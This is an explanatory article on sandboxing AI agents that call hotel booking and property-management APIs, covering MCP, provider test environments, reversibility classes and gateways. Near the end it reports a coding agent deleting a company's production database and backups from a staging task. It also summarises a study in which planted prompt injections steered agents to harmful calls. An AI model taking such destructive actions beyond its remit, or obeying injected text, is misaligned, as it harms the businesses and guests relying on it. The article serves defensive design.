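# Sandboxing the API calls of AI agents that use booking and property-management systems

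## How an agent reaches a booking system, and what "sandbox" can mean

Sandboxing means running software in a place where its mistakes cannot damage anything outside. Hotels and travel companies have a new reason to care about it because they have begun to connect AI agents to their reservation systems. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a structured request (a tool call), ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next call. If one of the tools cancels reservations, a model that misreads a message can cancel a guest's booking by mistake.

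An agent's calls end up in one of two kinds of system. A property-management system (PMS) is the software in which a hotel keeps its reservations, rooms, rates, guest records and bills. A booking API lets outside software search, book, change and cancel stays with a travel company. A program called a channel manager usually connects the PMS to the travel sites, sending new bookings to the PMS and the hotel's free rooms and prices to the sites. Mews (2026), a PMS vendor in Amsterdam, says that the average hotel uses eight to ten software vendors, and that Mews's own forthcoming channel manager will connect hotels to more than 400 travel sites.

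Agents can already reach these systems, though there is stronger public evidence of them reading data than writing it. Hancz (2025) announced in *Apaleo becomes first property management platform to launch MCP server* on 22 September 2025 that agents could read and act on data in Apaleo's PMS, including by modifying bookings. Apaleo said at the time that it had over 2,000 properties in more than 30 countries. However, nearly every use in the company's current Apaleo store listing is a look-up of arrivals, availability or revenue. Booking.com also runs an MCP server for approved partners, which covers travel search but not the creation of orders, according to *About Booking.com MCP server*. *About Booking.com Connector* describes the company's connector for the chatbot Claude, with which travellers search in the chat and complete the booking on Booking.com.

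Some deployed agents write data to booking or property-management systems. Lodging Magazine's *Rio Las Vegas Launches AI-Powered Hotel Booking* reports that guests of one Las Vegas resort can reserve and pay for a room inside ChatGPT. At the hotel group THE FLAG, according to Hotel Management Network, an agent turns the comments on guests' reservations into tasks for staff without human intervention. Nearly all of this information comes from vendors' announcements, which establish that the connections exist but give little idea of how often agents use them to change reservations.

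### From a guest's message to a changed reservation

The example throughout is an invented hotel with 120 rooms and an AI agent as its assistant. The assistant reads guests' messages, changes and cancels reservations in the PMS, and uses a booking API to book overflow guests into other hotels on nights when the hotel has sold too many rooms. One morning a guest with two reservations, one for this Friday and one for a week in March, writes that she can't make Friday and would like to cancel.

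The hotel's messaging software passes the text to the program that runs the model. That program also has to give the model a list of the available tools. Most of the systems above do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server describes its tools to an agent and receives tool calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate integration for every new tool.

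Under MCP, the program that runs the model acts as a client. It requests a list of tools from the server and gets each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. In the November 2025 revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the model then selects a tool, the client sends the call, the server returns a result and the client passes it back to the model, after which the cycle repeats.

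No step in this sequence requires a person to review the call. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call but does not require this. Because the protocol also prescribes no particular form of user interaction, a program that sends every call without asking anyone can still conform to the standard.

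For the guest's cancellation, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_reservations",
    "arguments": {
      "ReservationIds": ["<identifier of the Friday reservation>"],
      "PostCancellationFee": false,
      "Notes": "Guest asked by message to cancel"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer fields are an envelope, the same one that Booking.com sets out for hotel searches in its developer guide, *Build a custom integration*. The `jsonrpc` field fixes the message format, `id` lets the client match the reply to the request, `method` marks the message as a tool call, and `params` holds the tool's name and its arguments. The tool's name here is made up. The arguments are real ones, from the cancel operation of the Mews PMS as *reservations cancel*, an independent rendering of Mews's API description, lists them:

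- `ReservationIds` is a list of the reservations to cancel, with at least one entry and at most 1,000. If the example hotel is full and its guests stay two nights on average, about 60 of them arrive each day, so a single call could cancel more than two weeks of arrivals.
- `PostCancellationFee` determines whether the PMS charges the fee that the guest's rate provides for. The default is false.
- `SendEmail` determines whether the guest gets a cancellation email. The default is true, and since the call above leaves the field out, an email will go to the guest although the model never requested one.
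- `Notes` is free text for the reason.

The request that reaches Mews also contains two tokens that identify and authorise the client application, the application's name and version, and an identifier for the hotel business. The model does not have to write any of these. In a third-party Mews tool on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the access settings are in a separate configuration object. The tool's code copies the model's arguments into a request to Mews's cancel address and returns the reply as text. The function is a few lines long and does not compare the reservation with the guest's message, so if the model picked the identifier of the March booking, Mews will cancel the March booking.

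The PMS changes the reservation's state to "Canceled", and the space becomes available for a new booking, as Mews explains to hotel staff. The channel manager can then offer the room on the travel sites, where someone else may book it. If the guest originally booked through such a site, the PMS record also includes that site's confirmation number, so two companies hold a record of the same stay. Mews' *Reservations* documents this field, using Booking.com as its example.

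Channel managers also send changes to Mews. To update a group booking, a channel manager has to send the whole group each time, and Mews treats any reservation missing from the message as cancelled. The assistant is therefore one of several systems writing to the same records, and a reservation can change after the model reads it but before its call arrives.

The reply travels back up the chain to the model. Booking.com's guide warns that a tool call can fail even when the HTTP status reports success, because that status only shows that the web server handled the request. The failure may be reported inside the message instead. For example, a hotel search with no matches returns an error whose text advises the assistant to suggest other dates or nearby areas to the traveller, and not to change the search on its own. Whether the assistant follows that advice depends on the model, unless the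 developer writes code to enforce it.

The overflow bookings pass through more systems. Bundleport's *MCP introduction* documents a server whose tools search for rooms, confirm bookings with traveller and payment details, and cancel them. A call goes from the agent through the MCP client and server to Bundleport's booking services, then through further integrations to the room providers. When the assistant moves a guest to a hotel across town, several companies therefore act on one line of text from a model.

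### Four meanings of "sandbox"

People who build these systems use "sandbox" for at least four arrangements, which sit at different points along the chain from agent to booking system and contain different things.

| Arrangement | Where it sits | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Provider test environment: a non-live copy or imitation of an API, run by the company that owns the API | At the far end, in place of the live API | Changes to reservations, charges and emails, so far as the provider has really cut the copy off from its live systems |
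| Simulated system: a stand-in for the PMS or booking system that the agent's developer builds and controls | On the developer's side, in place of the API and everything behind it | Every effect on guests and other companies, provided that all of the agent's tools point at the stand-in |
| Execution isolation: a container or virtual machine with limited files, network and privileges | Around the agent's own code | Damage to the host computer and its files, and connections to addresses that the operator has not allowed |
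| Gateway: software that checks, alters, delays or refuses each call | Between the agent and the live API | The calls that it refuses, and the ones it is still holding |

When hotel software companies say "sandbox", they usually mean the provider's version. Mews, for instance, gives channel managers one address for production and another for testing, which has the word "sandbox" in it. The two addresses differ only in the host name and an identifier at the end. A line of configuration can therefore determine whether a cancellation is a test or real, and the model may be unable to tell which from the tool names and arguments it sees.

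Test environments and simulated systems are used before launch. Mistakes made in them don't affect real guests, but they also can't fulfil a guest's request to cancel Friday, which requires a change to the live property-management system. Once the assistant goes live, only execution isolation and the gateway remain to protect that guest's reservation from the model's mistakes.

Researchers on agents use different categories. Zhou and colleagues treat sandboxing as the way to handle an agent that writes files, runs shell commands or calls external APIs. They include both cloud sandboxes, each with its own file-system snapshot and limits on network access, and permission modes in which a user approves every tool call. The table separates these into execution isolation and a simple gateway. Combining them does little harm for a coding agent, because it mostly works on files inside the sandbox.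 Zhou and colleagues also say that sandboxes make rollback feasible. This is true for files, but restoring a snapshot can't bring back a cancelled reservation, because the snapshot doesn't contain it.

### Why a container does not contain the call

Suppose the operator of the example hotel has properly isolated the assistant's code. The code runs in a container with no access to the rest of the machine, and network rules let it connect only to the PMS and the booking API. The model then confuses the guest's reservations and writes a call to cancel the March one.

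The mistaken call breaks none of the container's rules. It goes to an allowed address with valid tokens, as the correct call would, and differs from it only in one identifier. That identifier normally travels inside an encrypted connection, where an address filter cannot read it. Any software the operator adds to open the request and inspect its arguments is a gateway, wherever it runs. The PMS then cancels the booking on another company's server, and the resulting email and the room's return to sale happen there or in systems further downstream.

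Deleting the container afterwards does not undo any of this. Restoring it from a snapshot can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of the cancellation while the cancellation still stands. Mews lets staff restore a cancelled reservation for a limited period, but another guest may already have the room.

If the operator closed the network entirely, no wrong call would get out, but the assistant couldn't do the job the hotel bought it for. Isolation is still useful because it limits what faulty or hostile code can do to the host and which addresses it can connect to. An agent that can reach only two systems has fewer ways to do harm than one with access to the open internet. But the cancel call is on the allowed list because the hotel wants the assistant to cancel reservations, and the container has no way to block only the cancellations the hotel doesn't want.

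Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, distinguish five boundaries around an agent. One concerns how the agent gets access to tools, and another, the agent-execution boundary, is the point at which a decision becomes a real action. They argue that a well-isolated system separates planning from action enough that something can check, delay or block a bad decision before it has side effects, and that things go wrong when the system treats the model's output as ready to run. The Mews tool on Glama, taken alone, has no such separation. Their paper is a survey and an argument about design, so it gives no rate at which such checks catch wrong bookings, but the reasoning fits the hotel's case well. If the operator can't control the effect of a call once it has been sent, any check that could stop it has to happen before then.

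That makes the gateway the only one of the four that can stop a permitted but mistaken call to the live system, and it is harder to build than a container. The call to cancel the March booking is well formed and properly authorised. To catch it, the gateway needs information that isn't in the call, such as the guest's message or the dates of her two bookings, or a person who will look at both. Jing and colleagues also collect work on sequences of calls that look harmless individually but do damage together. This could happen at the example hotel on any overbooked night. The assistant cancels a guest's room because it has found her another across town, then the booking across town fails and she is left without a room. Each call would pass a check that looks at one call at a time.

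## Listing what each call can change and whether it can be undone

Before deciding which of the agent's calls to check, an operator should list every tool the agent has and record what each call changes, how many records it can change at once, who will notice, and what would undo the change. Every later control depends on this list, because a gateway can hold back risky calls only after someone has decided which calls are risky.

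*API Operations* is the place to start for a hotel that uses Mews. It indexes the Connector API, which outside software uses to read and change a hotel's data. Besides handling reservations, an integration with the right permissions can charge cards, merge guest profiles, change prices and cut room keys.

### Seven operations and who notices them

Cancelling a booking frees the room and can trigger an email to the guest and the person who made the booking. If the guest's bill is already closed, Mews also creates a rebate, an accounting entry that cancels out the bill. Mews can also send the cancellation to the channel manager, so the guest, the booker and a travel site may all receive a mistaken cancellation before hotel staff notice the error.

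The operation for charging a card creates a payment and takes the money through a payment processor. According to Mews' *Credit cards*, the request must name a card and an amount, but the reservation is optional, so a charge can go through without belonging to any stay. The cardholder will see the charge, and the hotel can refund it. A similarly named operation, "Add credit card payment", only records a payment that the hotel has already taken elsewhere, according to Mews' *Payments*. An agent that mixes up the two could charge a guest who has already paid, or mark an unpaid bill as paid. Mews deprecated the recording operation on 29 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but existing integrations can use it until January 2028.

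A mistaken refund is harder to reverse than a mistaken charge. The hotel can return money it charged by mistake, but to recover a refund it has to charge the guest again, which requires a working card and, in practice, the guest's agreement.

Changing a rate price affects every night in the requested date range. The assistant can read the current price first and restore it later, but anyone who booked in between has a reservation at the wrong price. If the assistant enters 19 euros instead of 190, customers may well notice the error before the staff do.

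The key-making operation sends a command to the hotel's key cutter to make a key for a reservation. Once someone has the key, changing the reservation does not get it back.

One operation deletes the identity documents listed in the request, and another deletes every identity document belonging to the guests listed. Guests have no obvious reason to complain about either, so the hotel may not find out until it needs the passport details. If the hotel kept a copy, it can add the document again. However, since July 2026 Mews has stored whether a document is verified, with a default of false, so a passport that staff had already checked could be restored as unverified.

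A call that sends a message to a guest can't be undone. The guest may read the message immediately, and the hotel can only follow it with a correction.

### Effects hidden in arguments and defaults

An operation's name gives little idea of how much it can change. *Cancel reservation*, which Mews did not publish itself, is the source for the cancel call's limit of 1,000 reservations and its default email. Both probably still hold, because Mews's own changelog for 20 January to 19 November 2026 lists no change to the operation. An operator can check the email default by cancelling a test reservation without the `SendEmail` field and seeing whether an email arrives.

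If the assistant cancels the right booking but leaves out `PostCancellationFee`, the default can cost the hotel a fee it was entitled to.

A tool that wraps the API can hide these settings or break them. The third-party tool in Glama's *cancelReservations* has no `SendEmail` field and its schema allows no extra fields, so the model cannot turn the email off. Its fee field is called `ChargeCancellationFee`, which is not the name in Mews's reference, and the code passes the arguments on unchanged. If Mews ignores the unfamiliar name, the guest pays no fee even when the model's call specifies one. Mews does ignore at least one outdated name. It renamed a filter for payout searches on 2 October 2026, and requests that use the old name return unfiltered results. The inventory therefore has to cover both the tool definition given to the model and the request that reaches the PMS.

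Some documented parameters have no effect. Mews listed `CheckOverbooking` and `CheckRateApplicability` as parameters for updating reservations until May 2026, when it removed them from the documentation and explained that it had never implemented them in that operation. A developer who had set `CheckOverbooking` to true could reasonably have assumed that Mews was checking for overbooking when it wasn't.

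A request can also cancel reservations by leaving them out, as in the group updates that channel managers send through Mews's separate Channel Manager API. If the list of reservations is null or empty, Mews cancels the whole group. Suppose a wedding party has 30 reservations and a program is changing one guest's arrival date. If it loads only the first 20 reservations and sends those back with the change, Mews cancels the other ten, even though the message doesn't mention cancellation. The immediate reply shows only whether Mews accepted the message for processing. Confirmation comes separately.

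The example assistant uses the Connector API and wouldn't send such a message itself. But any tool that replaces a whole list can delete entries in the same way, so the inventory should mark those tools as able to delete.

Other companies have made different choices, which means that an inventory written for one provider can't be reused for another:

- WebHotelier, a hotel booking system, sends no cancellation email by default. It makes the API user responsible for telling the guest and the hotel, and for applying fees correctly.
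- SiteMinder's *Cancel Reservation* describes an operation that refuses to cancel non-refundable bookings and returns an error.
- Sabre's *Cancel Reservations Notification* describes one of two almost identical cancel methods at Sabre, a travel technology company. The ordinary method returns an error if the booking's terms don't allow cancellation, and the notification method ignores those terms.

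### When a cancelled reservation can come back

The assistant has no obvious way to undo a cancellation it made by mistake. Mews's index includes operations to add, update, confirm and cancel reservations, but none to restore them. A staff member with permission to create and manage reservations has to restore the reservation in Mews's own interface.

The reservation must also be inside the hotel's "editable history window", which Mews describes as a setting for how far in the past staff can change reservations, up to a maximum of seven days. So the hotel should be able to restore the guest's March booking until shortly after its dates have passed. Even within that window, Mews can't restore the reservation if the cancellation created a rebate that the hotel has already billed to the customer.

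A restored reservation also differs from the original. Mews removes the cancellation fee and warns that automatic payments have been switched off, and staff must correct payment statuses and card charges by hand. Restoring a block of rooms held for a group does not restore the individual reservations, as Mews explains in *How to restore a canceled availability block*. When Mews introduced the restore button in May 2023, hotels in France and Guadeloupe couldn't use it because of financial regulations, according to Mews' *Release notes* (2023).

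Restoring a reservation record doesn't guarantee that a room is still available. On a quiet night, the hotel can use any free room of the same type. If a trade fair has filled the town, the last room of that type may sell within the hour, and restoring the first guest's reservation then leaves the hotel with more guests than rooms. The chance of undoing the call therefore depends on demand for that night, which the call doesn't include.

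The deadline can be much shorter in other systems. According to Yanolja Cloud Solution's *Is it possible to undo Cancel reservations in PMS?*, the undo function works only for cancellations made before the night audit, when a hotel closes its accounts for the day.

### Five classes of reversibility

An operator could record all this in free text, but software needs something it can compare. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, propose five classes:

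- R0, no effect: the call changes nothing outside.
- R1, restorable: the actor can put back the exact earlier state.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a cost that is limited and known in advance.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here.
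- R4, irreversible: the call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate.

Each class comes with a suggested level of autonomy, from acting freely at R0 to never acting alone at R4.

R1 is the hardest class to qualify for, because exact restoration has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already be able to write it back without help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. The mistaken March cancellation meets only the first condition. Mews keeps the old details, but the assistant can't restore them, and by then the guest has received an email and travel sites may already list the room as available.

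The table applies the classes to the example hotel. These are judgements for this hotel's arrangements, not ratings from the study.

| Call | Who notices | What puts it back | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a reservation | Nobody | Nothing to put back | R0 |
| Edit an internal note | Staff | The old text, written back | R1, if the program saved the old text |
| Charge a card | The guest | A refund | R2, if the refund is complete and its cost known |
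| Book an overflow room with free cancellation | The other hotel | Cancelling before the deadline | R2 |
| Cancel a reservation | Guest, booker, channel manager | Staff restore it, if a room is free | R3 |
| Refund a payment | The guest | A new charge that the guest accepts | R3 |
| Change a price on public sale | Travellers, later staff | The old price, plus a decision by staff on each booking made meanwhile | R3 |
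| Cut a room key | Whoever gets the key | Staff collect the key or disable it | R3 |
| Delete identity documents | Perhaps nobody for weeks | A saved copy, if there is one | R4 without a copy |
| Message a guest | The guest | Nothing | R4 |

Several of these entries depend on how the rules treat side effects. A call's worst effect normally determines its class, but Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for notifications that merely accompany a change, so the cancellation email doesn't raise the cancel call above R3. This seems too lenient for a hotel, since a guest who reads that her stay is cancelled may book somewhere else. The operator could reasonably treat the call as R4 when it sends an email and R3 when it doesn't.

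The scheme classes each tool by its broadest effect, and additional rules can lower the class for narrowly defined arguments. If an argument is missing, the higher class stays unless a rule explicitly covers that case. This suits the Mews cancel call, which sends an email by default. Calls the software doesn't recognise count as R4.

The classes don't reflect how much damage a call does. Charges of 10 euros and 10,000 euros can both be R2, and cancelling one reservation or 1,000 is R3, so the operator needs separate caps on the amount charged and the number of reservations cancelled.

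A class can also go out of date without any change to the tool. In November 2026 Mews published a policy of removing any permission that an integration hasn't used for 12 months. An assistant that charges cards every day but hasn't issued a refund for a year could lose the permission to refund, and its charges would no longer be R2. A call can also become easier to undo. Closing a bill used to rule out further changes to it, but in September Mews introduced a restricted operation that credits a closed bill and moves its items to a new one. Someone has to reread the changelog and update the inventory.

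### Why MCP's own hints are not enough

MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools. The hints indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, and whether it can interact with outside entities, such as the web, or only with a closed system. Under the specification, a client should not trust these hints unless it trusts the server.

Even hints that developers set honestly don't describe how to reverse a call, who is allowed to do so, what it costs or how long the option lasts, all of which an inventory needs. Waghmare and Sufi assign read-only tools to class R0, other open-world tools to R4, closed-world tools that can destroy something to R3, and the remaining closed-world tools to R1. No combination of hints gives R2. A developer might mark the hotel's card-charging tool as closed-world and non-destructive because it works inside the PMS and only adds a payment.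 The tool would then be classed as R1, and the study's default software, which requests approval from R2 upwards, would not request it before a charge.

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each tool a draft class, placing 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118, or about a quarter, had hints that led to a different class. The hints were stricter than the registry for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. For 20 tools, a client relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry's class required. Ten of those 20 were labeled read-only in their hints but rated irreversible in the registry.

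These figures measure disagreement with draft labels, which may be wrong. The two authors drafted and audited the labels with AI assistance, and one of them, Sufi, then reviewed 150 of the tools. Of the 148 ratings he gave, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. He gave 139 of them by approving an AI's proposed ratings in batches, so his review wasn't an independent check.

The disagreement was worst for R1. The review included all 31 tools in that class, and Sufi kept only one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. R1 is the highest class in which the scheme lets an agent act first and notify someone afterwards, so an operator should be most sceptical of the entries it has marked "restorable" in its own inventory.

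Experiments with real tools also showed that an undo can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, followed by an edit from somebody else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. Restoring the file only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the versions fixed the mistake and kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits that overlapped. At the hotel, if the assistant damages a reservation at nine and reception adds a late arrival at ten, restoring the copy saved before the damage also deletes the late arrival.

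Database and version-control tools had similar problems. Deleting a table that the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had added since. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control system, lost the record of an unfinished merge, even though the registry rated the commit R1. The software applied its own rules correctly in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so passing them doesn't establish that the rules are right.

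### What the classes would have caught in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the classes would have stopped harmful calls. In 2,158 recorded agent runs from two existing benchmarks, they counted the calls for which different policies would have required approval. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted prompt injection, which is text in the agent's data that the agent may wrongly follow as an instruction. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

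The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link it to a particular call in 29 of them. Asking before every write would have paused 18 of those 29 calls. Combining the classes with a guard that tracks what the agent has read would have paused all 29. Once the agent has read data, this guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

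All 11 additional catches came from treating web retrieval as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same as the simple policy. The result is a good reason to look closely at tools that seem only to read, but it does little to justify the five classes themselves, since the simple policy needs no classes.

The guard didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. On the ordinary tasks, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, or more than once in every five calls, compared with 1,895 times for the simple policy. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks that the agent originally completed would have finished without a request. An operator who adopts the default settings should expect to need staff available to answer these requests. The replay can't show whether those staff would have decided correctly, or what the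 agent would have done after a refusal.

All the recordings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may make different calls and be vulnerable to different attacks. The evidence on travel is even more limited. In 200 airline customer-service runs, the guard and the simple policy would each have asked 332 times. An attack succeeded in only one of the benchmark's 140 travel runs with planted attacks, and the researchers couldn't link it to a particular call, so the replay contains no case in which either policy would have stopped an attack on a booking.

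## Choosing and using a booking provider's test environment

A developer can confirm many entries in the inventory without involving a guest by making the call in a provider's test environment and watching what happens. The example hotel needs two test environments, one for its PMS and one for the booking API that finds rooms for overflow guests. It has to test with the companies it will use live, because passing one company's tests reveals little about another company's API. Test environments differ so much that a hotel should compare them before it signs with a booking provider.

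On the PMS side, Mews' *Environments* describes a set of demo hotels. On the booking side, Booking.com's *Demand API sandbox* imitates the API its partners use to search for and book stays. Expedia Group has three separate arrangements. Its *Booking test requests* covers the Rapid API, its *XAP API Sandbox Guidance* covers a second API for hotels and flights, and its *Intro to the Sandbox Data Management API* covers the supply side, where hotels' software receives and manages bookings. Emerging Travel Group supplies hotel rates for other companies to resell, and its *Sandbox* lists ways to trigger particular errors.

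| Environment | What separates test from live | Credentials | Do changes persist? | Payment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com, *Demand API sandbox* | A separate address | The production key | Yes, but perhaps only until Monday | A real card, charged and then refunded | Car rental |
| Expedia Group, Rapid API | A `test` header, or the separate address test.ean.com | The same kind of key and signature as production | Not with the header; the test address creates a mock booking | Header values imitate declined cards and failed payment checks | Real prices and availability |
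| Expedia Group, XAP | A separate address | The production key | Hardly, since most replies are fixed | No payment operation | Most replies that depend on the request |
| Expedia Group, supply side | Separate addresses | A token from the sandbox's own token service | Yes, until the developer deletes them | Simulated virtual cards | A choice of rooms and rate plans |
| Mews, demo hotels | A separate address | Separate demo tokens | Yes | Test card numbers, for channel managers | Privacy, because the tokens are public |
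| Emerging Travel Group, sandbox | A separate address | A separate sandbox key | Yes, for orders | No card payments | Card payments and some errors |

A wrong address is more dangerous when the sandbox and the live system share credentials. *Production readiness checklist* tells Booking.com's partners to go live by changing the addresses or environment variables they used for the sandbox. If someone makes that change too early, the key still works and the requests reach the live system. Booking.com limits the danger by returning an error or an empty result when a request sent to the live address names a sandbox property. A test that uses only the seven listed test properties therefore can't book a real room. An agent that searches by city isn't protected in this way, because the live system will return real hotels.

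According to Mews' *Authentication*, each environment requires different tokens, so a demo token sent to the live address shouldn't work. This matters because the Windows app that links Mews to key cutters and kiosks uses the live environment by default, and Mews tells testers to change the address themselves.

The Mews demo hotels suit the assistant's main job, because a reservation created there stays in place for later calls. Mews' *Demo environment* says developers can sign in to the demo hotel's own screens to check that their reservations have arrived. But anyone can use the published tokens, so another developer may alter a reservation during a test. Mews also forbids real data, so the example hotel can't load a copy of its own bookings. Mews' *Getting started* says developers can request a dedicated demo property, and an agent test that depends on exact records should use one. For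 testing payments, the channel-manager edition of Mews' *Environments* lists card numbers that its test properties accept.

Request limits affect how much testing is practical. Booking.com allows 50 sandbox requests a minute, so 5,000 requests take at least 100 minutes. Mews allows 200 requests per access token in 30 seconds, so the same run would take about 12 minutes if nobody else is using the token.

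Some test environments make real bookings. Besides its sandbox, Emerging Travel Group has a "test environment" at the same address as production. Its test key can book only one hotel, `test_hotel_do_not_book`, and the company's *Authorization* warns that these are real bookings with full financial responsibility. Some partners may have no alternative, since the sandbox is open only to new partners who began integrating in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the company's *Cancel booking*.

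Booking.com has a similar arrangement for companies that build hotel software. Its *Environment* page describes a mock that returns example replies and a production setting that sends requests to the live API, where developers must be careful to use only test properties. Booking.com recommends using the mock for every operation that writes data and keeping test and real properties in separate accounts.

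### Failing open and failing closed

Expedia's Rapid API offers two ways to test, one much safer than the other. In the riskier one, the developer adds an HTTP header (a labelled line sent alongside a web request's main content) named `test`, whose value selects the reply. On a booking request, `standard` returns a success, `cc_declined` returns a declined card and `rooms_unavailable` returns the error for a room that is no longer available. If the header is missing or invalid, Expedia processes the booking live.

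The safer way is to send requests to test.ean.com, which never makes a live booking, whatever the headers contain. Expedia Group tells developers to use it before launch, and they can keep using it afterwards.

A safeguard fails open if a fault in it lets the dangerous action through, and fails closed if a fault stops the action. The header fails open because the booking is real if the software omits it. Emerging Travel Group's test key fails closed because trying to book a real hotel with it returns a `sandbox_restriction` error, according to the company's *Best Practices for API*.

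Someone could also configure the live address instead of the separate test address by mistake, but software can check that setting once before a run, whereas the header has to be right on every request. Code that retries a failed request might rebuild it without the header, or a proxy might remove headers it doesn't recognise.

A wrong value in the header can also result in a live booking. According to Expedia Group's *Shopping test requests*, a search request needs `unknown_internal_error` to imitate an internal error, but a booking request needs `internal_server_error`. If a developer copies the search value into a booking request, the booking is live under Expedia's rule because that value isn't on the booking list.

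Suppose each booking call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the header, and a test run makes 5,000 calls that would each create a live booking without it. The expected number of live bookings is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. The chance that every call keeps its header is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one live booking is about 99%. That chance passes 50% after about 700 calls. To keep it below 1% for the whole run, the software could lose the header no more than about once in 500,000 calls.

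The loss rate is invented, and real faults tend to cluster. If only the retry code drops the header, every retried booking goes live and the others remain tests. Or there might be a one-in-1,000 chance that a configuration mistake removes the header from the entire run. The expected number of live bookings is still five, but 999 runs in 1,000 send no live requests and the other sends 5,000. Made-up card details would probably stop many of those bookings, but a developer shouldn't rely on that when the safe address is available.

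### What a live test booking costs

Expedia allows live tests in the final stages before launch. The developer makes an ordinary booking with a real card and no test header, then cancels it. Expedia advises choosing a stay at least 60 to 90 days ahead, in a room with no cancellation penalty, and checking that a room labelled refundable really is. Some properties charge for cancelling even within the free period. The developer must cancel within 48 hours, and should allow five business days for Expedia to process the refund and 30 business days for the credit to reach the card. Expedia takes no responsibility for charges from non-refundable rates.

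An accidental live booking is made without any of these precautions. The agent may have picked a non-refundable room for tomorrow, and nobody knows there is anything to cancel. If the five bookings in the example cost 300 euros each, the hotel has 1,500 euros tied up for weeks, or loses it. The five hotels that were booked have also taken rooms off sale for guests who don't exist.

Even a deliberate live test covers little of the assistant's job, which is to find a room across town for tonight, when free cancellation has often ended. A test booking made three months ahead can confirm that the live connection and the payment work, but it doesn't reproduce the rushed decision that the hotel wants the assistant to handle.

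Booking.com's sandbox can involve real money too. *Accommodation payments quick guide* tells developers to test online payments using a real card with enough funds, and says Booking.com refunds the charge the following Monday. An automated run of 100 prepaid bookings at 200 euros each would tie up 20,000 euros until the refunds arrive, so the test program should cap the number of paid bookings and their total cost.

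For payment tests on the supply side, *Testing your integration* advises Booking.com's partners to make test reservations with flexible cancellation and cancel them while cancellation is still free. It also tells them to get a property's consent before testing on its live reservations.

### Keeping a test run off the live system

The program that runs the agent, not the model, should select the environment. The tool definitions given to the model therefore shouldn't include a field for the address, the key or a test flag. The program reads these from its configuration and adds them to every request. If the developer needs Rapid's header to produce an error, one shared function should attach the header, including on retries, and send the request to test.ean.com. Expedia's tables have separate columns for live and test, so the developer can check that the header's value works on the test endpoint.

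Telling the model that it is in a test environment doesn't confine its calls. In April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a company's internal test copy, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took one API call, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane said his company had created the agent's token only to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete production data.

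According to robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*, when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. But the outcome doesn't depend on the explanation, because the agent's token gave it access to production regardless of what it believed.

During tests, the network should also block the live address. The operator of the example hotel would allow api.mews-demo.com and test.ean.com, and block api.mews.com and api.ean.com. If someone configures a live address by mistake, the request fails and no guest is affected. The rules for Mews have to use host names because Mews doesn't supply a list of its servers' IP addresses.

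This protection works only if the test and live environments have different addresses. It can't distinguish a Rapid request sent to the live address with the `test` header from one sent there without it, or Emerging Travel Group's test hotel from its real ones. Developers should prefer a separate test address wherever there is one. Booking.com's sandbox doesn't include car rental, so Booking.com tells developers to use production for it. An agent under test therefore shouldn't have a car-rental tool.

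Before the agent makes its first call, the program should confirm which hotel it has reached. Mews has a read-only operation that returns the property's details, including its identifier and name. The example in Mews' *Getting started* returns "Connector API Hotel (Net Pricing) TEST". A start-up check for that hotel could look like this:

```python
TEST_HOST = "api.mews-demo.com"
TEST_HOTELS = {"c65ea6e9-2340-42f4-9136-ab3a00b6da22"}

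if configured_host != TEST_HOST:
    raise SystemExit("Wrong address: stopping")

reply = get_configuration()   # read-only; raises an error if it fails
if reply["Enterprise"]["Id"] not in TEST_HOTELS:
    raise SystemExit("Unknown hotel: stopping")
```

The check compares the property's identifier rather than its name because hotel staff could give a real property a name with "test" in it. If the request times out or the reply has no identifier, the program stops with an error before the agent starts.

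With Booking.com, the program can confirm that it is using the sandbox by looking up a sandbox property, since the live system returns an error or nothing for it. Rapid's fixed replies may not match the property in the request, so with Rapid the program should check the API address instead. A developer should never test the barrier by trying to book a real hotel, because the booking will go through if the barrier is broken.

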